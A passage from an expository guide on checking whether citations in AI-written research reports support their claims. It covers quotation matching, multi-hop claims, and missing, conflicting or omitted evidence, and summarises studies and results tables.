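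Today's models can often supply such quotations without special training. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on 222 medical questions. GPT-4o-mini had written the questions from 74 sections of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections and had to follow each claim with a section identifier and an exact quotation.

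A program checked whether each claim had a quotation and whether the cited section contained it. It ignored differences in capital letters, spacing and similar formatting. It also accepted an ellipsis if the words on either side appeared in the section in the right order. The ellipsis rule is convenient, but it can accept a quotation that contradicts its source. If the Northfield newsletter reads "Absences fell in ninth grade but not in every year group", the quotation "Absences fell … in every year group" would pass.

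Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether the genuine quotations fully supported the claim. It saw only the question, the claim and the quotations, and the verdict was the majority of three attempts. These are the results for seven of the fourteen models, as shares of all their claims:

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Supported after a further search |
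|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most models quoted accurately, and all of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but they often supported only part of the claim. In one answer, it wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Its claims were also long, which made them harder to support with a short quotation, though GPT-5.4 did better on claims of similar length.

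The last column adds claims for which DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the quoting model had read. Most of the gaps therefore seem to occur because the models quoted too little text. When Zhang and colleagues told the models to quote support for every point, most improved, but a gap remained. The search results are less certain than the quotation matches because they depend on the same model that judged support.

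To check those judgments, two of the researchers labelled 70 cases without seeing the model's verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.853 between the two researchers, and 0.858 and 0.810 between each of them and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This is encouraging, but 70 cases is a small sample for about 7,000 verdicts, and neither researcher was independent of the study. Two other models that repeated the judging agreed less closely with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 0.788 and 0.647. The questions were also unusually favourable, because the guidelines were known to contain the answers.

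A complete, accurate quotation can mislead too. Suppose the Northfield newsletter says, "Some parents had hoped that absences would fall by a third." The report could quote the last six words as proof that the school officially expected this drop. The page is real and the words match, but the newsletter only describes what some parents hoped and doesn't mention a forecast by the school. To notice this, the checker has to read the whole sentence and compare its meaning with the claim.

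## Checking claims that rest on several sources

Some claims are supported only by two or more passages together. Suppose the report on school start times states that the largest school in the district now starts lessons at 8:45, and cites two sources. A district table shows that Northfield School has the most pupils, but it gives no lesson times. The Northfield newsletter announces the move to 8:45 but doesn't mention the school's size.

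Researchers call this a *multi-hop claim*, and each hop is a fact that the checker has to take from a passage. The name "Northfield School" connects the two hops here, and it appears in both sources but not in the claim.

When a claim depends on two sources together, a checker that tests them one at a time will return "not addressed" for each and flag the claim even if it is well supported. Showing the checker both sources at once removes that problem, but the checker can still combine them wrongly. For example, a claim about the largest school might rely on a table to identify the school and a newsletter for the rest. If the table's largest school is Northfield Primary and the newsletter comes from the Northfield secondary school, the claim is unsupported even though both sources contain the word "Northfield".

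Claims that only list facts are easier to check. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training deep research agents, uses a checking prompt with the example "A launched in 2024 and raised $10 million", where each of two sources covers one half. The prompt instructs the checker to split the claim and judge what the sources cover together. Both halves are about A, so the checker can confirm them in either order. With the school claim, the checker has to read the table first to find out whose timetable to look for.

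The checking prompt in *CompareDR* lets several sources support a claim together but forbids the checker from adding missing premises. It also has a "partial" verdict for a source that covers only one component of the claim, which is useful because it keeps the newsletter in consideration until the checker has read the table. Hirsch and colleagues test whole sentences against several passages together. A model collects every passage that supports any part of the sentence, drops those the writer didn't cite, and checks whether the rest still establish the sentence.

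### What one-by-one testing loses

*Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) measured the harm from testing passages separately. In its question-answering experiments, a program retrieves passages and a filter discards those that seem irrelevant. One question asks which government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell* held. A passage about the film identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and a passage about Temple gives the position. The question doesn't mention Temple, so a filter that compares each passage with the question may well discard the passage about her.

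Kumar tested three signals that such a filter could use:

- *Embedding similarity*: a model converts the question and the passage into lists of numbers, and the score measures how similar the lists are.
- *Entailment*: a small language model estimates the probability that the passage implies a statement made from the question. For example, "Who directed Inception?" becomes "a person directed Inception".
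- *Structure*: a program compares the grammatical roles in the two texts, such as subject and object.

The metric is AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen necessary passage scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On 500 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, similarity scored 0.887, entailment 0.643 and structure 0.620. Entailment did worse on two other multi-hop datasets, scoring 0.523 and 0.560. Similarity did best, but search programs already use it to retrieve passages, and it was better at finding the passage that the question names (0.927) than the one containing the answer (0.796).

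Kumar then gave the entailment model two passages at once and, to test it under the best conditions, included the correct answer in the statement. AUC rose from 0.664 for single passages to 0.881 for pairs. The extra text doesn't explain the rise, because the pairs with both necessary passages were the shortest, yet the model gave them an average entailment probability of 0.540, compared with 0.127 for pairs with one and 0.025 for pairs with neither. The same model judged support well on SQuAD, a dataset whose questions need only one passage, where its AUC was 0.951.

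Asking about one link at a time also helped. The MuSiQue dataset divides each question into sub-questions. The entailment model's AUC for finding the passage behind a later link was 0.546 with the original question and 0.840 with the right sub-question and the earlier answers filled in. In the film example, that sub-question would be which government position Shirley Temple held.

Writing the sub-questions automatically was harder. A small language model that saw only the original question produced sub-questions that scored 0.533, slightly worse than not dividing the question. When the model also saw the top retrieved passage, the score rose to 0.637. That gain disappeared when the passage was the wrong one, and almost disappeared for questions with three or four links.

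These results are for entailment models with at most 435 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model may recognise that a passage supplies half of an argument. The task also differs from source checking, because a report's citations already identify the relevant sources. Still, the study gives a good reason not to discard a cited source merely because it doesn't support the claim by itself. On HotpotQA, filtering passages individually cut the share of exactly correct answers from 47.0% to 33.6%. Selecting the best pair did no better than keeping all five retrieved passages, so the simplest option is to give the checker everything the writer cited for the claim.

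### True parts that don't fit together

A checker can approve an unsupported claim even when it has all the evidence. Suppose one paragraph of the Northfield newsletter says that ninth-graders missed three fewer days, and another says that the count covered only pupils who walk to school. A report then claims that ninth-graders missed three fewer days whether they walked or took the bus. A checker that only confirms the number will miss that the count left out pupils who took the bus.

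In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) built a test from claims like this. They argue that ordinary tests can't reveal the problem, because the false claims in those tests usually contain one conspicuous error, such as a changed number. A checker that looks only at the most prominent detail will do as well on such claims as one that checks every detail.

The researchers built harder claims from true claims about clinical trial reports, tables and charts. For each source, GPT-5-mini listed five directly stated facts, wrote three statements that each combined at least two of them, and then drew three broader conclusions. It next corrupted one of the combined statements or conclusions, for example by extending a result to the wrong group, and wrote a claim based on it, while keeping the directly stated facts correct. One researcher read the results and kept 583 of 685 claims.

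The tests covered eight commercial models and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The table gives results for five of the commercial models on clinical trial reports, with about 200 claims of each type.

| Model | Detection rate, ordinary errors | Detection rate, faulty combinations | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 19.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 24.3% |
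| GPT-5-mini | 91.1% | 84.7% | 16.3% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 76.8% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% | 73.9% | 13.9% |

All eight commercial models detected fewer faulty combinations than ordinary errors, on all three types of source. The largest drop was on charts, where Gemini 3.0 Flash detected 87.3% of ordinary errors but 60.6% of faulty combinations. The models that caught the most faulty combinations also tended to reject more supported claims, so part of their advantage comes from rejecting more claims overall.

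Liu and colleagues then did some of the work for the models. Supplying the relevant facts as a list made no consistent difference, which suggests that the models already had the facts but failed to put them together. Adding the statements that connected those facts did help. Adding the final conclusions brought detection close to 100% on trial reports and tables, which is unsurprising because the conclusions nearly state the answer.

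Stricter instructions didn't solve this. The researchers told Gemini 3.0 Flash to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it. In one version, they also told it to list the parts first. The model then caught more faulty combinations but also rejected more supported claims. Training a small model on such examples had much the same effect.

Each claim combined information from a single source, such as two sentences of one trial report or two columns of one table. Combining information from separate documents is probably harder, because they may use different names, dates and definitions for the same thing.

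### Failing to find and failing to combine

When a checker gets a multi-hop claim wrong, it may have overlooked a passage or failed to connect the passages it noticed. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) tried to separate these failures. They asked questions that required two documents, placed those two among sixteen irrelevant ones, and varied where those two appeared.

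Models often overlook documents in certain positions, and when a question needed two documents, the one in the more easily overlooked position largely determined the result. Ministral-8B, a small open model, answered 29.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly when both documents were in the first third of the text and 18.7% when both were in the middle third. With one document in each of these positions, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of those two results. The researchers call this the *weakest link effect*.

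They then told the models which two documents contained the answer. This raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the documents were in the last third, so some of the errors had come from failing to find the evidence. Other errors remained even when the models received only the two necessary documents. In that condition, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 40% of questions correctly, compared with an average of 23% when it had all eighteen documents. The scoring required the exact wording of the expected answer. A more lenient rule would have added roughly 8 to 15 points, but the models would still have failed many times to combine the evidence from the two documents.

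Qwen3-8B largely overcame the problem of finding evidence when run in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. It did at least as well with eighteen documents as with only the two it needed. But this is one small model, and its score on MuSiQue still rose by about 3 to 5 points when it was given the location of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters.

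Combining many links remains difficult for much stronger models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, search tools and a folder of invented financial documents. When the folder contained only the necessary documents, all six answered every two-link question correctly, but they scored between 55% and 86% on five-link questions. Adding irrelevant documents lowered the five-link range to 38–71%. The drop from two links to five is large, but the exact percentages deserve little weight because there were only seven five-link questions, which each model attempted three times, and Sánchez found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the grading program scored answers.

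Sometimes the search finds the right passage, but the passage lacks the necessary fact. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, cite a passage that names Trey Parker as a creator of *South Park* but doesn't give his place of birth. They tested a question-answering system based on GPT-4.1-mini on 6,401 steps of questions from the MuSiQue dataset. In 30.7% of the steps, the system hadn't retrieved the passage that the dataset lists as necessary. In another 27.3%, it had retrieved the passage, but a judge model could not find the required fact.

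The second figure depends heavily on the counting rule. A stricter count includes only steps where the system had retrieved the passage listed for that step, and there the fact was missing in 598 of 3,275 cases (18%). Under either count, searching again helped only when the passage was missing. A report's citation can fail similarly, by leading to a page on the right subject that doesn't contain the linking fact.

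### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose a claim has four links, and the checker judges each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that it judges all four correctly is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

With ten links, the probability falls to 60%. To judge all four links correctly 95% of the time, the checker would need to be right about 98.7% of the time on each.

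If the checker approves a claim only when every link passes, most of its errors are false alarms. When all four links are sound, it rejects the claim 19% of the time. When one link is broken, the claim gets through only if the checker misses the broken link and passes the other three, which happens about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95³). So a long chain mainly adds to the reviewer's work rather than hiding bad claims, at least when the error lies in one of the links.

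Errors are not independent when one mistake affects several links. For example, a checker that confuses Northfield School with Northfield Primary may misjudge everything the report claims about the school. This doesn't necessarily make the checker less likely to get every link right. If it is right 95% of the time on each of four links, the probability that it gets all four right is between 80%, when its errors never coincide, and 95%, when they always do. Independent errors give about 81%, which is near the bottom of that range.

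More seriously, accuracy may not stay at 95% as the chain grows. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three models received chains of facts mixed with decoys and had to answer questions without writing out their reasoning. All three answered at least 94% of three-link questions correctly. If each link were equally hard, they should have scored about 88% on six links (0.94²). Kimi scored 29%, and DeepSeek and Nemotron did no better than chance. This is a good reason to let a checker write out its steps. It also means that nobody can predict a checker's accuracy on long chains by multiplying its accuracy on short ones.

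Finding evidence for a later link can also depend on resolving an earlier one, since a system can't search for the actress's career until it has identified her. In the study by Mo and colleagues, the passages the system gathered contained the necessary fact for 68.5% of first links but only 18.5% of fourth links.

One remedy is to check each step before the next one relies on it. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) tested this in *SAFE*, with a system unrelated to the claim-splitting method of the same name. A model answers a question one step at a time, and each step states a relation between two things, such as a film and its director. A separately trained checker compares each step with the passages. If it finds an error, it explains the problem and suggests a correction before the model continues.

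Across five small and medium-sized models and 3,000 questions, this raised average accuracy by 8.8 points, to 85.6%. When the models checked their own steps instead, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%, which supports using a separate checker. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained about 3 points on only 300 questions each, or nine to ten questions. Kwon and colleagues also removed questions for which they could not trace a complete path through the evidence, and the sources behind a real report will often be less tidy.

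### Checking the links, then the inference

A finished report doesn't let the checker correct the writer midway, but the checker can still work in the same order:

1. *Split the claim into links.* Replace each description with the name of the thing it refers to. The school claim becomes "Northfield School is the largest school in the district" and "Northfield School starts lessons at 8:45".
2. *Check each link.* Compare it with all the cited sources, and record the passage that supports it.
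3. *Check the inference.* Give a model only the links that passed and the original claim, and ask whether the claim follows.

*ReflectFact* (2026), a method for checking multi-hop claims, also starts by identifying the unnamed people or things a claim refers to. This usually requires reading a source. For example, a checker can't tell from the school claim alone that the largest school is Northfield. The first two steps therefore alternate, and each confirmed link supplies the name needed for the next.

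The third step is easy to omit because a claim looks fully checked once all its links pass. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) asked a model which film had the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. The model correctly established that Nicole Holofcener, born in 1960, directed *Please Give*, that Norman Jewison, born in 1926, directed *Moonstruck*, and that Jewison was born first. But it then answered "Please Give" instead of *Moonstruck*.

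Human annotators examined 2,598 such answers from three small and medium-sized models. Among the answers in which the evidence supported every step, 145 (7%) had reasoning that either pursued the wrong question or failed to establish the answer given.

Three standard methods for comparing claims with evidence, including VeriScore, caught at most 11% of these cases when set to flag no more than 5% of fully sound answers. At the same setting, the best of them caught 41% of answers with an unsupported step.

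Two other judges did better without seeing the evidence. One compared the reasoning with the question and caught 67% of the cases where the reasoning addressed the wrong question. The other compared the reasoning with the final answer and caught 57% of the cases where the reasoning established the correct answer but the model gave a different one. Each judge alone caught about 42% of the 145 cases, so even a dedicated check of the inference will miss many errors.

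When a claim in a research report combines statements from several sources, a checker has to establish whether those statements refer to the same thing, period and measure, and whether the claim needs a premise that no source supplies.

None of these studies tested the full procedure on research reports. The work by Liu and colleagues also suggests that a model told to be strict about the inference will reject some sound ones. So when a claim fails the inference check, the reviewer should see the links, their passages and the reason for the failure. For the school claim, that might be two short quotations and the question of whether the table and the newsletter refer to the same Northfield.

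## Handling missing, partial and conflicting evidence

A checker can't settle every claim from the sources it has. Suppose the report on school start times claims that absences among Northfield's ninth-graders fell by a fifth after the school moved its first lesson to 8:45, and cites the school newsletter. The evidence could fall short in five ways:

| Situation | Example | What the checker should return | What the reviewer should do next |
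|---|---|---|---|
| The source is silent | The newsletter doesn't mention absences | Not addressed | Look for another source, without assuming the claim is false |
| The source supports a weaker claim | The newsletter reports a fall but gives no figure | Not addressed, plus the wording the source does support | Weaken the claim or find a source for the figure |
| The relevant part is missing | The program loaded two of the newsletter's eight pages | Check incomplete, plus a list of what it read | Get the remaining pages and repeat the check |
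| Sources disagree | The newsletter reports a fall of a fifth, but a district table that the report also cites shows no change | Conflicting, plus both passages | Compare the dates, pupils and definitions |
| The report omits contrary evidence | The newsletter supports the claim, but a district study that the report doesn't cite found no change | Supported | Search separately for contrary evidence |

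Besides the three basic verdicts, the checker needs a "conflicting" verdict and a way to report that it couldn't finish. If it returned "not addressed" after reading only two of eight pages, the reviewer might look for a new source when the old one was fine.

The second row matters because writers often overstate what a source shows. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, examined 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Most of the unsupported claims exaggerated the video or added details it didn't contain, such as an exact percentage, rather than contradicting it. The share of claims judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7% across three judge models, depending on how much exaggeration each accepted. Returning the weaker wording lets the reviewer decide how much to accept.

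### Evidence that never reached the checker

A "not addressed" verdict can mean that the source lacks the evidence, that the program didn't retrieve the right passage, or that the checker had the passage and misjudged it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by recording every passage that a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, received while checking 293 claims.

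The first tests used small collections in which the evidence was easy to find. For 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence, a single search found all of it. The system still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled, although the model had all the evidence it needed for 33 of them. The model gave no verdict on 15 of those 33, and automatic safety rules cancelled its verdict on the other 18.

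One cancelled verdict concerned the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. In its written reasoning, the model correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this claim, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no supporting passage was found. Searching again would not have fixed this error.

Evidence became harder to find when the researchers switched to 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and large archives of web pages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Methods that searched repeatedly did not recover the loss, although they had needed two to nine times as many model calls in the small collections.

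Incomplete evidence can also look like a contradiction. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, a 2026 comparison of fact-checking models, gives the example of a claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. A system retrieved a passage about a different group in the trial, where the reduction was 70%, and wrongly marked the claim as refuted.

A source checker can often avoid this problem by reading the whole cited document. If the document is too long for that, the verdict should list the pages or sections the checker read.

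### Why models answer without enough evidence

Models often fill gaps in a text with facts they learned in training. To study this, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when a text is enough to answer a question. A context is *sufficient* for a question if the information in it supports a plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

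A checker can first determine whether the source has enough information to settle the claim and, if it does, whether the source supports or contradicts it. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the information was sufficient in 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Models handled insufficient evidence less well when their task was to answer questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions when it had no retrieved text, but only 18.6% when it did. Some of this drop was appropriate, because the text often contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues found that models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient.

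Leading models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly without sufficient context, sometimes from memory and sometimes by guessing between two options. Answering without enough evidence is therefore easy to overlook in a checker. If most claims in a report are true, a checker that relies on memory will usually return the expected verdict, even when the cited source contains nothing relevant.

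*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers made some of these by deleting necessary background from mathematics and science problems. Larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, and often invented the missing information. Their reasoning sometimes included doubts that were missing from their final answers.

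This complicates the earlier advice to let a checker write out its steps, because writing them out may also help it construct an answer that the source doesn't support. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions describing when to decline helped both kinds of model. The models in their study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

### Removing the evidence

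Deleting the evidence and asking again is a direct way to test whether a checker relies on its source. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and a numbered list of sentences. Each model returned a verdict and the sentences it cited as evidence. The researchers deleted those sentences, asked for a new verdict, and repeated the process for four rounds.

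If a_0 is the model's accuracy with all the sentences and a_r is its accuracy after r rounds of deletion, the share of accuracy it keeps is

g_r = a_r / a_0.

Every claim in the test was one that the original evidence supported or refuted. An ideal checker would therefore switch to "not enough information" once that evidence was gone, and g_r would fall to zero. These are the results on claims about Wikipedia articles:

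| Model | Accuracy with evidence | Share kept after one deletion | Share kept after four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with evidence removed | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

The results after one deletion are hard to interpret because an article may state the same fact twice. Repetition is less likely to explain the results after four deletions, when GPT-4o mini still kept about a fifth of its accuracy.

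The last two rows are the most useful. Training Llama in the ordinary way, on claims that always came with their evidence, made it much more accurate, but its answers barely changed when the evidence was removed. Deng and colleagues then trained it on each claim both with and without the evidence, rewarding the answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. This nearly eliminated the problem on Wikipedia claims, with little loss of accuracy. On climate claims, however, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary training.

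Anyone who runs a checker can use the deletion test, which removes the quoted passage and repeats the check. If the verdict is still "supported", the support comes either from another passage, which the checker should be able to quote, or from the model's memory.

Sometimes a checker quotes a passage that only shares a topic or a word with the claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. In one condition, they replaced each claim's evidence with passages on similar topics that annotators had written for other claims.

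Qwen 3.5 9B still returned a definite verdict on 43 claims, and 27 of those verdicts matched the fact-checkers' own. The 27B version returned one on 21 claims, and 17 matched. The verdicts matched either because the models remembered the facts or because some passages happened to be relevant.

The researchers also tested a system in which several copies of a model propose evidence and another copy reviews it. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", the 9B version quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365. The reviewing copy accepted this as proof that the claim came from a prank website, and the system labelled the claim refuted. The quotation was genuine, so a program that only matched its words against the source would have passed it.

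A checker can also be forced into an answer if its only verdicts are "true" and "false", because it cannot report that the source doesn't address the claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests models' encyclopedic knowledge, gives its checker a third verdict, "insufficient", and a strict rule that missing evidence never counts as refutation. Without the rule, according to the paper, a checker confuses the two and overstates the number of false claims.

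### Withholding too often

A checker can avoid unsupported verdicts by rarely giving any, but the reviewer then has to check the undecided claims. When Pavlíček and colleagues supplied the proper evidence for the 300 AVeriTeC claims, the 27B model returned "not enough information" 151 times and the 9B model 93 times, although only 45 claims had that label. The larger model was right on 156 claims overall and the smaller one on 186.

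One claim named two men who had gone to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the jail sentences but didn't name the men. The 9B model accepted the claim, while the 27B model withheld a verdict. The official label was "supported", but withholding a verdict seems better for a research report because the passage doesn't establish who the men were. A reviewer could confirm the names in a minute if the checker explained what was missing.

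Applying a strict standard to every claim gives the reviewer more to check by hand. The 27B model withheld a verdict on 59 of the 105 supported claims. At that rate, a report with 270 supported claims would leave the reviewer about 150 to check. Automatic rules can also be too strict. In the study that traced evidence through the search, Pavlíček and colleagues found that their safety rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC claims by six points.

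For oversight, wrongly withholding a verdict is usually less harmful than wrongly marking a claim "supported", since the reviewer still sees the claim. But a reviewer with an hour can't look at 150 claims, so the explanation matters as much as the verdict. A reviewer can deal with "The source gives the sentence but not the names" much more quickly than "not enough information".

### When the sources disagree

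AVeriTeC has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Models use the last one too rarely. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested language models as judges on 150 AVeriTeC claims labelled as conflicting. The instructions described the conflicting verdict in detail, forbade choosing a side in such cases, and included three examples. A panel of three models still chose a side on 18.7% of the claims, and four newer models tested individually did so on 21.3% to 48.0%.

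One of the claims was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96. A threshold that sends only low-confidence verdicts to a person would have missed this case. More searching wouldn't have helped either, because the panel already had both the refuting evidence and the qualification.

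Xu then asked the models in a new conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them identified the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had previously chosen a side despite it. They reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of cases where choosing a side had been right. It therefore seems worth asking about conflict separately, before asking for a verdict. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which show internal signs that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway.

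The exact rates depend on labels that may be unreliable. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* points out that AVeriTeC's fourth verdict covers both conflicting evidence and claims that use evidence selectively. One example was labeled "conflicting" although the evidence contained only one side. Every model in that comparison scored below 0.18 out of 1 on this verdict, partly because of the label.

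A research report needs the two judgments kept separate. When sources conflict, the checker has read both and can return the relevant passages. For the Northfield claim, the reviewer would then ask whether the newsletter and the district table cover the same pupils and months, and whether both count late arrivals as absences. Often one of these differences explains the disagreement, and the report can state the claim more precisely. If none does, the report should give both figures. Selective use of evidence is harder to detect because the opposing evidence may be missing from the report.

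### Counter-evidence that doesn't exist yet

Even a thorough search may find nothing against a false claim, because direct counter-evidence usually appears only after someone has investigated the claim. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a claim that half a million sharks could die to make COVID-19 vaccines. Automated fact-checkers refute a claim by finding a text that contradicts it, but before this rumour spread, nobody had reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks.

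Professional fact-checkers solve this by asking what the claim is based on. The shark claim assumed that the vaccines would use squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. Showing that this assumption was false removed the reason to believe the claim, without directly proving the opposite.

Glockner and colleagues studied 100 false claims from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes, 75 of which suited text-based checking. Fact-checkers had refuted only 20 of the 75 (26.7%) with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49 (65.3%), they needed to know the claim's own source or reasoning. They rejected another five because no trustworthy evidence supported them.

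Search engines can make automated checkers look better than they are by finding the fact-checkers' own articles. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, a dataset with evidence from Google searches. For 69.7% of them, the evidence included a published fact-check or a text that appeared to repeat its conclusion. A model trained on the PolitiFact claims classified 59% correctly when the evidence contained such material and 26% when it didn't.

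Newer tests are designed to prevent this. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that extended AVeriTeC to claims with images. The organisers supplied web pages from before each claim's date and excluded fact-checking sites. A verdict counted only if the system also found at least 30% of the reference evidence. The best of six systems scored 54.6% on 352 claims, compared with 11.4% for the organisers' basic system.

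These results partly answer the objection. Annotators labelled 78% of the test claims as refuted using evidence from before the claim, so relevant evidence often exists by the time a claim is made. But the claims came from published fact-checks, so someone had already worked out where to look, and the organisers made sure the supplied collection included the right pages. A checker with a new claim has neither advantage. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) also found that models judged false claims less well than true ones, and did worse on local news and on facts that change.

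The objection is weaker for research reports with citations, because the checker can see what each claim supposedly rests on. If a report cites a newsletter for the claim that absences at Northfield fell by a fifth, and the newsletter doesn't mention absences, the reviewer can remove the claim or ask for a better source without proving it false. That matters because nobody is likely to publish an article denying such a claim. This works less well if the writer produced the claim from memory and added the citation afterwards, since rejecting the citation then leaves the claim's real basis unknown.

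### Evidence that the report leaves out

Omission is the hardest of the five situations because nothing in the report reveals it. Two writers could produce the same sentence about absences and cite the same newsletter, one after searching widely and finding nothing else, the other after ignoring a district study that showed no change. A checker that compares the sentence with the newsletter receives identical input in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. A more capable model can't solve this, because the district study isn't part of the comparison.

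The extra information can come from the writer's search log, if the reviewer has it. A program can list the pages that the writer opened but didn't cite, and a checker can compare them with the report's conclusions. That would expose the second writer. It wouldn't expose a writer who searched only for evidence in favour, which is why an independent search is also necessary:

1. *Choose the main conclusions.* Searching for evidence against every minor detail would take too long.
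2. *Search without the report's citations.* Use neutral queries, such as "school start times and absences", as well as queries for the opposite result.
3. *Check each result against the claim.* Confirm that it concerns the same group, period and measure, and that it isn't a copy of a source the report already cites.
4. *Record the search.* "Twelve searches found no contrary study" is an accurate result. "No contrary evidence exists" is not.

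Searching for contrary evidence takes a moderate amount of computing. In the small collections that Pavlíček and colleagues used, a model that chose its own searches needed about four to seven calls per claim. At that rate, checking ten main conclusions would take 40 to 70 calls, and checking 300 claims would take 1,200 to 2,100. Human time matters more, because someone has to judge whether each contrary result is relevant and reliable.

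There is little evidence that further searching or a dedicated search for counter-evidence improves accuracy. In the same study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the searching model showed no clear improvement over a single search, including on 714 additional Wikipedia claims. Their other study assigned one copy of a model to find counter-evidence and missing qualifications. The full system, which also had proposing and reviewing copies, used more than four times as much text per claim as a single 9B model. It was right on 164 of 300 claims, compared with 186 for the single model, mainly because the full system withheld so many verdicts. Using the single model's verdict whenever the full system withheld one raised the total to 195, but asking the single model five times and taking the majority verdict gave 196.

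These experiments leave open whether looking for omitted evidence is useful. The model seeking counter-evidence could read only the same passages as the other models, so it couldn't find a new source. The search experiments measured whether the final verdict on a claim was correct, not how often a search finds a contrary study that a writer left out. A suitable test would take reports with known omissions and count the omissions found and the irrelevant objections raised. The React 365 case suggests that there could be many irrelevant objections.

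Until someone runs such a test, a reviewer has reason to spend some time on a few independent searches, starting with the conclusions readers are most likely to act on. For the Northfield report, searching for district attendance data would be more informative than checking the newsletter again.

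## Error rates found in AI-written research reports

By different estimates, from about one in ten to more than half of the cited claims in AI-written research reports lack support. In a report with 300 cited claims, that would be about 30 to more than 150 unsupported claims. The estimates cover different AI systems and use different rules for counting failures, so a reviewer needs to know what each figure measures before using it to plan the work.

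### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

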